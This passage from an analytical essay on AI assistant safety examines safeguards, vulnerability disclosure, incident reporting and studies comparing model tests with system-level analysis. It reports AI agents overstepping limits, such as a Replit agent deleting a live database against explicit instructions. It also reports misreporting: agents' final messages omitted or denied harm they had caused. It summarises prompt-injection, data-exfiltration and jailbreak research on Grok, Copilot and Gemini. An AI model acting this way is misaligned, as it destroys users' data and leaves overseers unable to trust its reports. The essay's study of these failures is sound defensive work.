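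Other campaigns used the same gap. *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (Tech Edition, 2025) describes advertisements that targeted people looking for ChatGPT Atlas and led them to a shared conversation made to look like an installation guide. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* describes a variant in which attackers used the shared page to claim that the ChatGPT website was temporarily unavailable and to offer malware disguised as the desktop app.

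Testing the model might show whether it would write a harmful command, but not that an advertisement would lead a stranger to the answer. Google could screen such advertisements more strictly. OpenAI and xAI could state prominently on every shared page that an unknown person prepared it, and they could block commands known to be harmful. A reader who wants to free some disk space is much less able than these companies to detect the fraud.

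### Are users the weak link?

Some evidence suggests that users are partly at fault. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that the company describes as clearly dangerous. Yan's participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out, even though they had read a plain description of each one. People also turn off checks, but only when the interface lets them.

Designers often ask users for a decision they can't make. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer harmful requests when the screen also showed the restriction and the history, which supports this view. In Li and colleagues' travel task, people had to notice a wrong price without being told the right one. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. They may engage more with a plan because they can tell whether it does what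 they want, although rejecting a plan may have nothing to do with safety.

Missing information explains the invoice case better than carelessness does, but it doesn't explain why people approve a dangerous command written out in front of them. Designers are partly responsible for those approvals too, because they decide how many harmless requests people must also review. Habitual approval is as predictable as the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals, and a safeguard that depends on constant attention doesn't allow for it.

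Users would be better served by fewer decisions and more help with each one. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that automatically blocked actions when it found a violation or lacked the evidence to rule one out. In 120 attack runs with each of two small models, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When records were incomplete, however, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt also show whether the user can undo the action, so that users can focus on irreversible actions.

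In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checks would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, which extends them beyond programmers. This spares users many decisions they make badly, but they still have to decide whether to trust the checker. Most will know little about it except who made it and whether anything has gone wrong so far.

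## Who configures, repairs and answers for an assistant

Users who can't judge an assistant's safeguards depend on other people to set them up and repair them. At the accountancy firm, those people work for several companies. The table lists safeguards for the firm's assistant and shows who could apply each one, who would probably learn first that it had failed, and who would bear the main loss.

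| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Who probably learns first of a failure | Who bears the main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit each task to one client's files | The administrator, if the developer has built the setting | The client who receives the wrong file | The client whose file it was |
| Keep outsiders' emails out of answers | The administrator | The developer, from its logs | The firm and its clients |
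| Show whose data an attachment contains | The developer | The client who receives the wrong file | The client whose data it was |
| Read each draft before approving it | The employee | The client who receives the wrong file | The client whose data it was |
| Make confidentiality labels work | The developer | An employee who sees a labelled email in an answer | The firm and the client the email concerns |
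| Send the courier add-on only an address and a time | The developer | The courier company | The restaurant's owner |
| Guard the add-on's stored access to the calendar | The add-on's maker | The add-on's maker | The firm and its clients |

Clients bear at least part of the loss in every row, but they can't apply any of the safeguards. The firm has some reason to protect them, because a client who discovers a leak may leave or sue. But someone has to tell the client first, and the courier company might never realise that a note about a hospital was a mistake.

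The restaurant can complain to the firm it hired, but its waiters, whose pay details were in the misdirected file, have no contract with the firm or the developer. If a fault on the developer's servers was the cause, the developer would have to tell the firm, the firm would have to tell the restaurant, and the restaurant would have to tell the waiters. Any of the three might wait to be certain, or decide that the matter was too small to mention.

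The last row doesn't involve the language model. Suppose the add-on's maker stores an access token, a digital key that lets its servers read the employee's calendar while her laptop is off. A thief who copies the token can read the calendar too, without using the assistant, so no test of the model would find this weakness. The administrator could cancel the token, but only if the add-on's maker noticed the theft and told him.

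### Settings that nobody chose

The administrator left the assistant's search at its default scope. Narrowing it might have brought complaints from staff who couldn't find things, while the clients it protected would never have known. He may also have taken the default as the developer's advice, which would be understandable, since the developer can learn from thousands of customers rather than one office.

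If 900 of 1,000 firms never open the settings page, the developer has in effect chosen the setting for those 900, even though it can answer that every customer was free to change it. The developer made that choice without knowing which folders hold each firm's payroll.

In November 2026, Grok Build, a coding agent made by SpaceXSI, leaked user data. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, attributed the leak to a flaw that exposed data from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, blamed default options. Repairing a flaw is the developer's responsibility, whereas users could in principle have changed a default. But if a default was the cause, it exposed even the data of the company that made the product, so an accountancy firm using it could hardly have been expected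 to prevent the leak.

A developer could require the administrator to choose a setting before the assistant starts work, and show how many files the assistant could access under each option. Some administrators would click through without reading, as employees do with approval prompts, but they would be asked once instead of hundreds of times.

### Reports closed as expected behaviour

When someone reports a weakness, the developer first has to decide whether it is one. If staff ask only whether the software departed from its intended behaviour, they can easily recognise a broken password check. They will have more trouble with an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's text, because its job is to work with the text it reads and it may seem to be behaving as intended.

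Johann Rehberger, whose blog documents many attacks on assistants, reported several problems with Grok to its maker, xAI. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes him saying that xAI closed them all as "Informational". Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, says that after he showed that users' chat messages could still leak, xAI closed his ticket again and claimed there was no practical impact. Three consenting users had reproduced the leak on the first try, and Rehberger thought the only real question was how severe the leak was.

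Once a developer closes a report in this way, nobody at the company has a deadline for fixing the problem, and customers probably never hear about it. Rehberger published his findings partly for that reason.

A rule that sorts vulnerability reports by their effect on one product can keep a developer from hearing about a method that does more damage elsewhere. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* says that Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme. The exclusion is reasonable, since a user who jailbreaks a model in her own conversation hasn't stolen anyone's data. But the security firm Adversa AI found one method that extracted private data from Grok and prohibited content from Gemini, and it didn't report the Gemini result to Google because of the exclusion. Google may have dealt with it anyway, since the method's success rate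 against Gemini had fallen sharply by August 2026.

### Two disclosures

In January 2026 Microsoft fixed Reprompt, a flaw in Copilot Personal that the security firm Varonis had reported. According to Fox News, Microsoft thanked Varonis and said it was adding further safeguards against similar techniques. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Fox News also noted that the business version, which the flaw didn't affect, has extra security such as data loss prevention. However, data loss prevention failed to keep labelled emails out of Copilot Chat that same winter.

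Adversa reported the Grok leak to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. According to The Register, xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August, and said the leak still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the first report. These dates come from Adversa's lead researcher. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to The Register. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published on 20 August, also described the leak as continuing.

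Repair speed alone doesn't distinguish Microsoft from xAI. Fox News doesn't say when Varonis reported Reprompt, so its account doesn't show how long Microsoft took to fix it. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, the earlier Copilot flaw, and by 19 August xAI had had less time than that to fix the Grok leak. But the public learned of EchoLeak after Microsoft had fixed it, and learned of the Grok leak before xAI had fixed it.

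Publishing a weakness early alerts criminals to it, but also lets users protect themselves, for instance by not asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar web pages. A firm whose staff used Grok couldn't have repaired it, because Grok runs on its maker's servers. The firm could only have told staff to stop using Grok or to avoid certain tasks, and it would have had to know about the leak to do so.

### When luck passes for safety

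If a flaw stays open for eleven weeks and nobody reports a theft, people inside the company may conclude that the flaw doesn't matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. Schneier (2016) quotes a description of people in an organisation becoming so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer see it as deviant, although outsiders do. One of Vaughan's cases is the space shuttle Challenger, which had design flaws in the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets.

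Rehberger applied the idea to AI in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies let unreliable model output trigger serious actions. When this goes well, as it usually does, they lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

Suppose the accountancy firm has a rule that a partner must read every message with a client's file attached. During the busiest week of January the partners skip the check, and nothing happens. By April nobody follows the rule. If skipping the check carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each month, the firm has a 79 per cent chance (0.99²⁴) of getting through two years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the practice was safe. It would be weaker evidence still if some leaks went unnoticed.

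This diagnosis doesn't fit every company that relaxes a rule, because some have good reasons. When Anthropic made automatic checks the default in its coding assistant, it published tests comparing them with people's approvals. Those tests have limits, but the partners at the accountancy firm have no comparable tests. Vaughan's concept also assumes that a rule existed, so it doesn't describe a firm that was in danger from the first day because it never had a rule about attachments.

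Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, agrees with Rehberger that people are coming to accept defences for AI that would be shocking in any other context. He also connects this to Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", the theory that some complex systems will produce accidents even when people run them carefully. If that applies to assistants, restoring the partner's check would help less than giving the assistant fewer files. Willison worries that people may not care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

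### An airline answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned who should pay for the loss of part of an air fare. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page stating that the discount wasn't available after travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

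To succeed, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, although the costs itemised in the decision for the two flights give a difference of $670.88.

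Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling concerns information on a company's website, not language models in particular. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In an email to other lawyers, Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

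It also leaves open how far a company can protect itself by contract. Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them, so the tribunal rejected the defence for lack of evidence. A participant in an email thread that Daly joined asked whether such a term would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

If the accountancy firm put an assistant on its website and it gave the bakery the wrong filing deadline, the same reasoning would make it hard for the firm to blame the software. The decision doesn't settle whether the firm could then recover its loss from the developer, which would depend heavily on their contract. It also offers little guidance on the waiters, who never consulted the assistant and so didn't rely on its answer.

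### Blaming the nearest person

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its site. When the restaurant complains about its payroll, the firm may be tempted to argue similarly that its employee should have checked the message. She approved it, her name is in the log, and blaming her has no consequences for anyone else.

The argument against blaming her is that she was closest to the accident but had little control over its causes. She chose neither the search setting nor what the approval screen showed. Her attention was also likely to fade. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* describes driving studies in which people paid less attention to the road as automation increased, and other research in which drivers overestimated how well they would respond to rare events. Punishing her also leaves the cause in place, since the next employee will face the same screen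 and settings.

The case for holding operators responsible is persuasive when the firm had a suitable setting and could have understood what it did. The firm chose to buy the assistant, connect it to every client's files and let it send messages, and it benefited from the time saved. The developer couldn't have known which spreadsheet belonged to which client. The case is not persuasive when Copilot ignored a firm's explicit rule on labelled emails, or for EchoLeak, which the researchers believed no administrator's setting could have stopped.

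Even when the reply is correct, the firm may just move the blame from the employee to the administrator. He may have had one afternoon to set up a product that the partners had already bought. If the partners gave him neither the time nor the information to do it properly, they are the operators whose choice mattered. The employee can also be at fault. She would have had much less excuse if the screen had clearly shown that the attachment contained the restaurant's payroll.

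### What incident reports leave out

To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator needs to know which settings were in force and who had been warned. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and reporting frameworks and found that they disagree about what to record. The quality of these records limits how well investigators can analyse the causes of an incident.

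Near misses are the clearest omission. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, so the two drafts that the employee's colleagues caught and deleted wouldn't count, even though they were the warning the administrator needed. The public AI Incident Database does accept events that nearly caused harm. Other high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Mandatory near-miss reporting would create more work for companies and regulators, particularly if people had to review every report by hand.

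The forms also differ in whose harm they cover. The European Commission's form focuses on users, and the restaurant wasn't a user of the assistant that leaked its payroll. The framework from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers a wider range of people and organisations, including businesses and children. It also covers how an organisation was using the system and whether several systems interacted. The Commission's form concentrates on identifying the product and its version, which wouldn't reveal that the administrator had left the search open to every client's files.

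Dates can be ambiguous too. The Commission asks when an incident ended but doesn't define the end. The firm might give the day it changed the search setting, while the restaurant might say the incident lasts until the bakery deletes the file. The template Sidhu and colleagues propose uses the date when the system returned to normal functioning. That definition doesn't fit the payroll case, because the system had been functioning normally all along.

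Their template improves on the others by letting third parties file reports and by asking separately about deployment settings and people who weren't users. But its timeline covers only the start, detection and end of an incident. It omits the date when someone first warned the developer, which is essential for judging xAI's response to the Grok leak.

Nobody can complete such a form alone, because the evidence is spread across developers, cloud companies, operators and the people affected. Automated monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six of the frameworks clearly described channels for reporting problems, but only Microsoft's and Nvidia's clearly described ways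 to trace what happens after other companies or users take up their systems or outputs. The companies may do more internally than these public documents describe.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an AI-written entry on the Grok leak, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026). The entry classifies the case as an incident because the harm is "actual and ongoing", and lists passwords among the stolen data. The Register describes only a demonstration, which sent out a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts. The OECD entry mentions that the flaw remained unpatched, but not that Adversa had told xAI about it eleven weeks earlier.

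## Whether this analysis finds failures that tests of the model miss

With a complete incident record, an investigator could explain how a developer's default, an administrator's oversight and an employee's approval combined to leak a payroll. Predicting such a leak is much harder than explaining it afterwards. People who recommend sociotechnical analysis often make several claims at once.

The most modest claim is that the analysis explains failures after they happen, and a convincing account of an incident is enough to support it. A stronger claim is that analysts can list failures beforehand, and supporting it requires a list written and dated before the incident. The claim that matters most to a company with a limited budget is that the analysis finds more failures than tests of the model do for the same effort, and only a fair comparison can support it.

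Suppose the accountancy firm commissions an analysis a week after the restaurant complains, and the analysts identify the search setting as a cause of the leak. That explains part of what happened, but the partners still don't know whether the same analysts would have picked out that setting from dozens of others before the complaint.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. It has four steps:

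1. Whether a text does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious page, can read just like an ordinary message about a deadline.
2. The model often can't see that use. A criminal who asks for the email doesn't have to show the model the malicious page.
3. Without that information, the model can't separate bad requests from good ones. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to refuse to write emails.
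4. Defences against misuse must therefore be mainly outside the model, such as software that scans incoming email and blocks known malicious addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to the first step, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all such images. So developers can sometimes make a model safe even when it can't tell good requests from bad ones, if refusing some good requests is an acceptable tradeoff.

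The second step is weaker for a deployed assistant than for a bare model. The accountancy firm's assistant can search the mailbox and may be able to see that a payroll belongs to the restaurant, but it can't see whether the restaurant has agreed to share the payroll unless somebody wrote that down.

The essay is mainly about misuse, where the user does the harm. The essay claims that its argument also applies, less strongly, to accidents and prompt injection, but it doesn't analyse those cases in full. Most failures in deployed assistants are of those two kinds, so the essay doesn't settle the matter for them.

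Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models is still useful. The remaining disagreement is about how often safety measures belong in the model.

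Both sides also mostly discuss where to prevent harm, which is a separate question from where to look for failures. A developer might find a weakness only by testing the complete assistant, then fix it by retraining the model.

### The same model alone and inside an assistant

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for failures in both places. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, set to use little reasoning. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly.

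Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then rewrote each request over four rounds, using the target's replies to improve the next attempt. GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the maximum score. The attacks succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests (39 per cent).

The researchers also built a simulated assistant that analyses sales for an online shop. It consisted of six agents with tools and stored data. Four user questions led to 29 calls to the model, each with its own mixture of conversation, tool results and memory. The researchers attacked the model in each of these contexts.

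| Attack | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks on 38 requests, four tries each | Model alone | 15 requests broken |
| The 15 prompts that had worked, used again | Each of the 29 contexts | 13% to 87% succeeded, depending on the context |
| New attacks on 15 of the 23 requests that had held, five tries each | Each of the 29 contexts | Average of 46% in contexts with a tool call, 37% in the others |
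| Successful prompts from those attacks, used again | The same contexts | Success fell by 50–80% |

The 29 contexts probably differ in how vulnerable they are, but by less than the measured range of 13 to 87 per cent, because each figure comes from only 15 prompts. If all the contexts had been equally vulnerable, with a true rate near a half, chance alone could have spread the results over about 50 percentage points, compared with the actual spread of 74.

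The reused prompts succeeded on average 57 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted them as a user's message, and 40 per cent when they inserted them as a tool's output. Wicaksono and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks become less effective when moved from the model to the assistant. But they had chosen these prompts because each had already worked once on the model alone. The prompts might well have become less effective on the model alone too, since prompts that had worked inside the assistant lost most of their effect when the researchers repeated them in the same place.

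### Are there failures that only an assistant has?

The paper's most striking claim is that it found "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, attacks that work inside an assistant but not on the model by itself. Its evidence is that the model refused some requests when tested alone but complied with them inside the assistant.

The attacker had four tries at each request on the model alone but 145 in the assistant, five in each of 29 contexts. If every try independently had a 2 per cent chance of success in both settings, the chance of at least one success would be about 8 per cent on the model alone (1 − 0.98⁴) and about 95 per cent in the assistant (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁵). A request could therefore easily fail on the model alone and succeed in the assistant even if the assistant made no individual try more likely to succeed.

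This objection does not apply to the averages for individual contexts, because those are based on five tries against four. If each try had a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, far below the 37 and 46 per cent that the researchers found.

But the researchers had selected these 15 requests because attacks on the model alone had failed for them, so the model's score on them was zero by construction. Some of those attacks may have failed only by luck. If all 38 requests had been equally hard and the tries independent, the original 39 per cent would imply a success rate of about 12 per cent per try. Five more tries per request on the model alone would then have succeeded for about 47 per cent of the 15, as many as succeeded in the assistant.

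The requests surely weren't all equally hard, so the true figure would be lower than 47 per cent. The researchers could find out how much lower by rerunning the 15 requests on the model alone, with as many tries as in the assistant. Without that control, the experiment doesn't establish that any of the failures were agentic-only.

The difference between contexts with and without a tool call is more informative, because both averages come from the same requests inside the same assistant. It suggests that a model's surroundings affect whether an attack succeeds, though the evidence comes from one model and one simulated shop.

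The study also involved no users or organisations. It compared a model alone with a model inside a scaffold, leaving out the administrator who chooses the settings and the employee who approves the message. It counted an attack as successful if the model wrote something harmful, and did not measure consequences such as a client's payroll reaching the wrong person.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

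Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, started from failures that had happened in practice. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline and tests whether the reported cause produces the harm.

In July 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared one database. The researchers built a copy of this arrangement in which an ordinary software-testing command wipes the live records. They also built a matched control in which the same command uses a temporary database. The two versions differ only in the reported cause, which the paper calls the hazard.

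The effect of the hazard on a given model is then

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

In the Replit case, current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

AI agents did most of the work, including searching for reports, comparing them with primary sources and building the replications. A model from a different company reviewed each replication. Ordinary code checked the final state of the files or accounts to determine whether harm had occurred, because agents' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

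The searches produced 253 incidents, of which 76 needed correcting against their sources and two conflicted with those sources. The researchers then built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them.

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models repeated the harm, with clear statistical support | 32 |
| Current models repeated the harm, but too rarely to be sure of the cause | 23 |
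| Current models repeated the harm, but no control was available | 2 |
| Only older or weaker models repeated the harm | 23 |
| A model repeated the harm after changes to the replication | 16 |
| No model repeated the harm | 12 |

Wang and colleagues report reproducing 89 per cent of the replications, counting every row except the last. The five current models reproduced 57 of the 108 in the main runs, or 53 per cent, which is the better figure for judging today's products.

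Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions, which used the same tasks without the hazard. Testing only with the control sessions would have revealed almost no harm.

The replications are much better evidence about causes than a plausible story, because they include controls. They support the claim that analysing the setting explains failures. They are weaker evidence about whether analysts can list failures before they happen, since the researchers learned from incident reports which hazard to include.

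### How much the model matters

Differences between replications accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models for only 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. This fairly describes their five models, which are all recent, but the choice of model still matters. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that the current five did not, and a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm less often than any of the five on the 63 replications it completed.

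O'Keefe's position gains some support from this. Nobody had changed the environment in those 23 cases, yet the stronger models avoided the harm.

The researchers also went back to 208 harmful sessions and changed one thing at a time just before the harmful step. In 53 sessions, a warning that stated the hazard and its consequence at least halved the harm wherever the warning was placed, which suggests that the agent had lacked this information. These cases fit the control-loop account, in which a controller acts on a wrong picture of the situation. In another 42 sessions, the agent went ahead even when a warning came immediately before the harmful step. Those failures look more like faults in the model, and most involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

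In ROGUE-AI, none of the models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions. But the simulated user always approved only what the task had asked for, and real people are less careful. Anthropic found that most of its testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The ROGUE-AI result therefore shows what an ideal reviewer could prevent, which is much more than a tired employee would.

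The replications also differ from products because they run in the researchers' own software. The researchers ran ten of them, all involving destructive actions, on two real coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both products repeated only the incident in which an agent deletes placeholders for files stored online, and both asked for permission in the Replit case. With the same models, the researchers' software caused about as much harm on these ten, so it doesn't seem to exaggerate the danger much. But ten cases are too few to show whether that holds for the other 98.

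### Harm without an attacker

Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. Only two were prompt injection. In most of the others, the agent did roughly what someone had asked but acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that nobody had checked.

The catalogue also contains 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. These give the opposite impression, because 76 of them were prompt injection. A company that read only security research would prepare for malicious instructions in strangers' emails but might still let a routine test reach its live database.

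The 62 cases don't prove that attackers are a minor problem. A company notices a deleted database within hours and may complain in public, but someone who steals data by injecting instructions into an email has reason to keep quiet. Coding agents also account for a third of the eligible incidents in the catalogue, so the pattern may not hold for assistants that mostly handle email.

The harm rates also need careful interpretation because the comparison depends on which attacks are included. For all five models, replications without an attacker had a higher harm rate than those involving prompt injection. The rates were 26 per cent and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 29 and 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers included other attacks, such as malicious add-ons, replications with an attacker had the higher rate for three of the five models.

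Despite these reservations, the catalogue is a good reason to use a method that covers honest mistakes, because an analyst who asks only what an attacker might do would probably overlook the employee with the wrong spreadsheet.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest collection of cases, 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers independently assigned each incident a single main failure, the one most directly connected to the harm, then settled their disagreements.

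| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The scope is much wider than assistants. It includes video recommendations, robotaxis, a school's weapons detector and apps that generate fake nude images, so the shares can't be applied directly to a product like Copilot.

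The categories were also hard to apply. Two coders identified the main failure in each of 150 sampled incidents, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest value conventionally accepted for even tentative conclusions. For example, the weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a technical failure, although they say it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

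Tests of the model might have caught some deployment failures. In one of the paper's examples, a Snapchat assistant discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester could have told the model the user's age and asked about the same topics. The paper's title implies that these systems had passed their tests, but Jiao and colleagues didn't record any test results for them. They make no causal claims and acknowledge that sudden, visible harm is more likely to be reported publicly.

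Another of their cases is harder for ordinary tests to catch. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The researchers argue that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply breaking a rule, so checking replies one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger. A weeks-long test that simulated a vulnerable teenager might, but few model tests do this.

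### What experienced testers report

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's products before others do. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, models made up 24 per cent of what the team examined, and the rest were apps and features, plugins, and copilots.

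The first of the eight lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Another is that red teaming differs from running a standard set of safety questions. They also distinguish attacks on a model from attacks on the system around it, and recommend considering the whole system. Their advice is credible because the team has tested so many products. But it comes from one company's experience rather than an experiment, so it can't show how many failures the team would have found by spending the same time on models alone.

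Comparisons between hazard-analysis methods don't show whether a company should spend money on analysis or on testing the model. If other experiments confirmed the savings from STPA that Leveson reports at a fertiliser plant, the company would know only which kind of analysis to choose.

### The earlier cases sorted

Another way to examine the claim is to sort the earlier cases into three groups: failures that a test of the model alone could have shown, failures that a test could have shown only if it included the model's setting, and failures that testing the model could not have shown.

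| Case | Could a model test have shown it? | Reason, or what the test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential | No | Microsoft's servers supplied text that they should have withheld |
| Advertisements led Mac users to malware in shared ChatGPT conversations | No | The victims trusted a page that a stranger had prepared |
| EchoLeak exposed private data through Copilot | Only with the setting | Internal documents, an outsider's email and the display software |
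| An invitation made Gemini leak a calendar | Only with the setting | Private meetings, permission to create events and the employer's sharing rules |
| An invitation made Gemini open windows | Only with the setting | An outsider's invitation and a connected home |
| Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address | Only with the setting | The stored address, the standing permission and an absent seller |
| Ash sent a stranger other people's emails | Only with the setting | Several people's messages, a named owner and a long conversation |
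| Ash obeyed an impostor | Only with the setting | Account IDs and a second channel with no record of the first |
| Malicious add-ons stole passwords from OpenClaw users | Only with the setting | A malicious add-on and permission to run its installer |
| Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund | Only with the setting | The airline's own refund rule |
| Jarvis disclosed its owner's bank details | Largely yes | One email, the owner's name and a stranger's request |

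Most of the cases partly support both sides. A tester with only the model would have missed them, but one who knew what to add to the test could have found many of them without a real company or real users. The main difficulty was knowing what to add, and a sociotechnical analysis could help with that.

ROGUE-AI shows how hard the middle cases can be to reproduce. EchoLeak was one of the 12 replications in which no model repeated the harm, and one older model recognised the injected request as an attack and refused it. A tester who ran that replication might have concluded that the product was safe, but the real flaw depended on several parts of Microsoft's software as well as the model.

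The table can't show what share of failures model tests would miss. All of these cases became public because something went wrong in a product or in a trial of one. If a developer finds a fault while testing a model and fixes it before release, the table has no incident to include. "Largely yes" would probably be a much more common answer if developers published every fault their tests caught.

### The case against

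Hindsight makes any method of explanation look better than it is. Once investigators know that the payroll leaked, they can trace a path back to the search setting and ignore the settings that never caused trouble. The same weakness affects the matching of eleven attacks to established principles by security researchers, described earlier. A list of hazards written before the incident would be better evidence, but only if it is reasonably short. A list as long as Hong and colleagues' 1,159 hazards is bound to include something that resembles almost any later accident.

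Another objection is that STPA could take someone weeks even for a small system. Wang and colleagues built their 108 replications for $3.28 each, or about $350 in all, and can rerun them on a new model for between $0.54 and $47. These figures exclude the researchers' time, and the replications cover only incidents that had already happened. Still, a developer that releases a model every few months could run such tests on each release, but it is unlikely to repeat a long analysis for each customer.

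Model tests are also covering more of the system around the model. Developers' system cards already report attacks on models working in browsers and coding environments, and ROGUE-AI adds simulated mailboxes, databases and wallets. As tests include more of these surroundings, they will find more of the failures that once needed a separate analysis. It is more useful to ask which parts of the system a given test leaves out than whether testing a model with a mailbox and tools still counts as testing the model, because the second question is only about definitions.

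Some parts of a deployment are difficult to simulate. A simulated mailbox wouldn't have contained the fault in Microsoft's servers, and it can't reproduce a particular accountancy firm's old file permissions or what an employee does at her fiftieth approval prompt. The argument for a wider analysis is strongest for these parts, but there is also the least evidence about them, because *Mind the Gap* and ROGUE-AI both left out real users and organisations.

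### An experiment that would settle it

To test this directly, researchers could give two teams the same assistant and budget, then count the failures each team finds. They could use the accountancy firm's assistant, with invented client records and staff who have agreed to take part. The developer would keep the model, software and settings unchanged during the study.

One team would analyse the relations. It would see the settings and documentation, interview the administrator and employees, and submit a list of predicted failures. Each prediction would have to be specific, such as "a spreadsheet with two clients' records will go to one of them without a warning" rather than "the assistant might leak data". The other team would test the model. It could use any inputs, including simulated tools, but would have no access to the firm's settings, servers or staff. Each team's budget would cover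 wages, computing and the time needed to learn its method.

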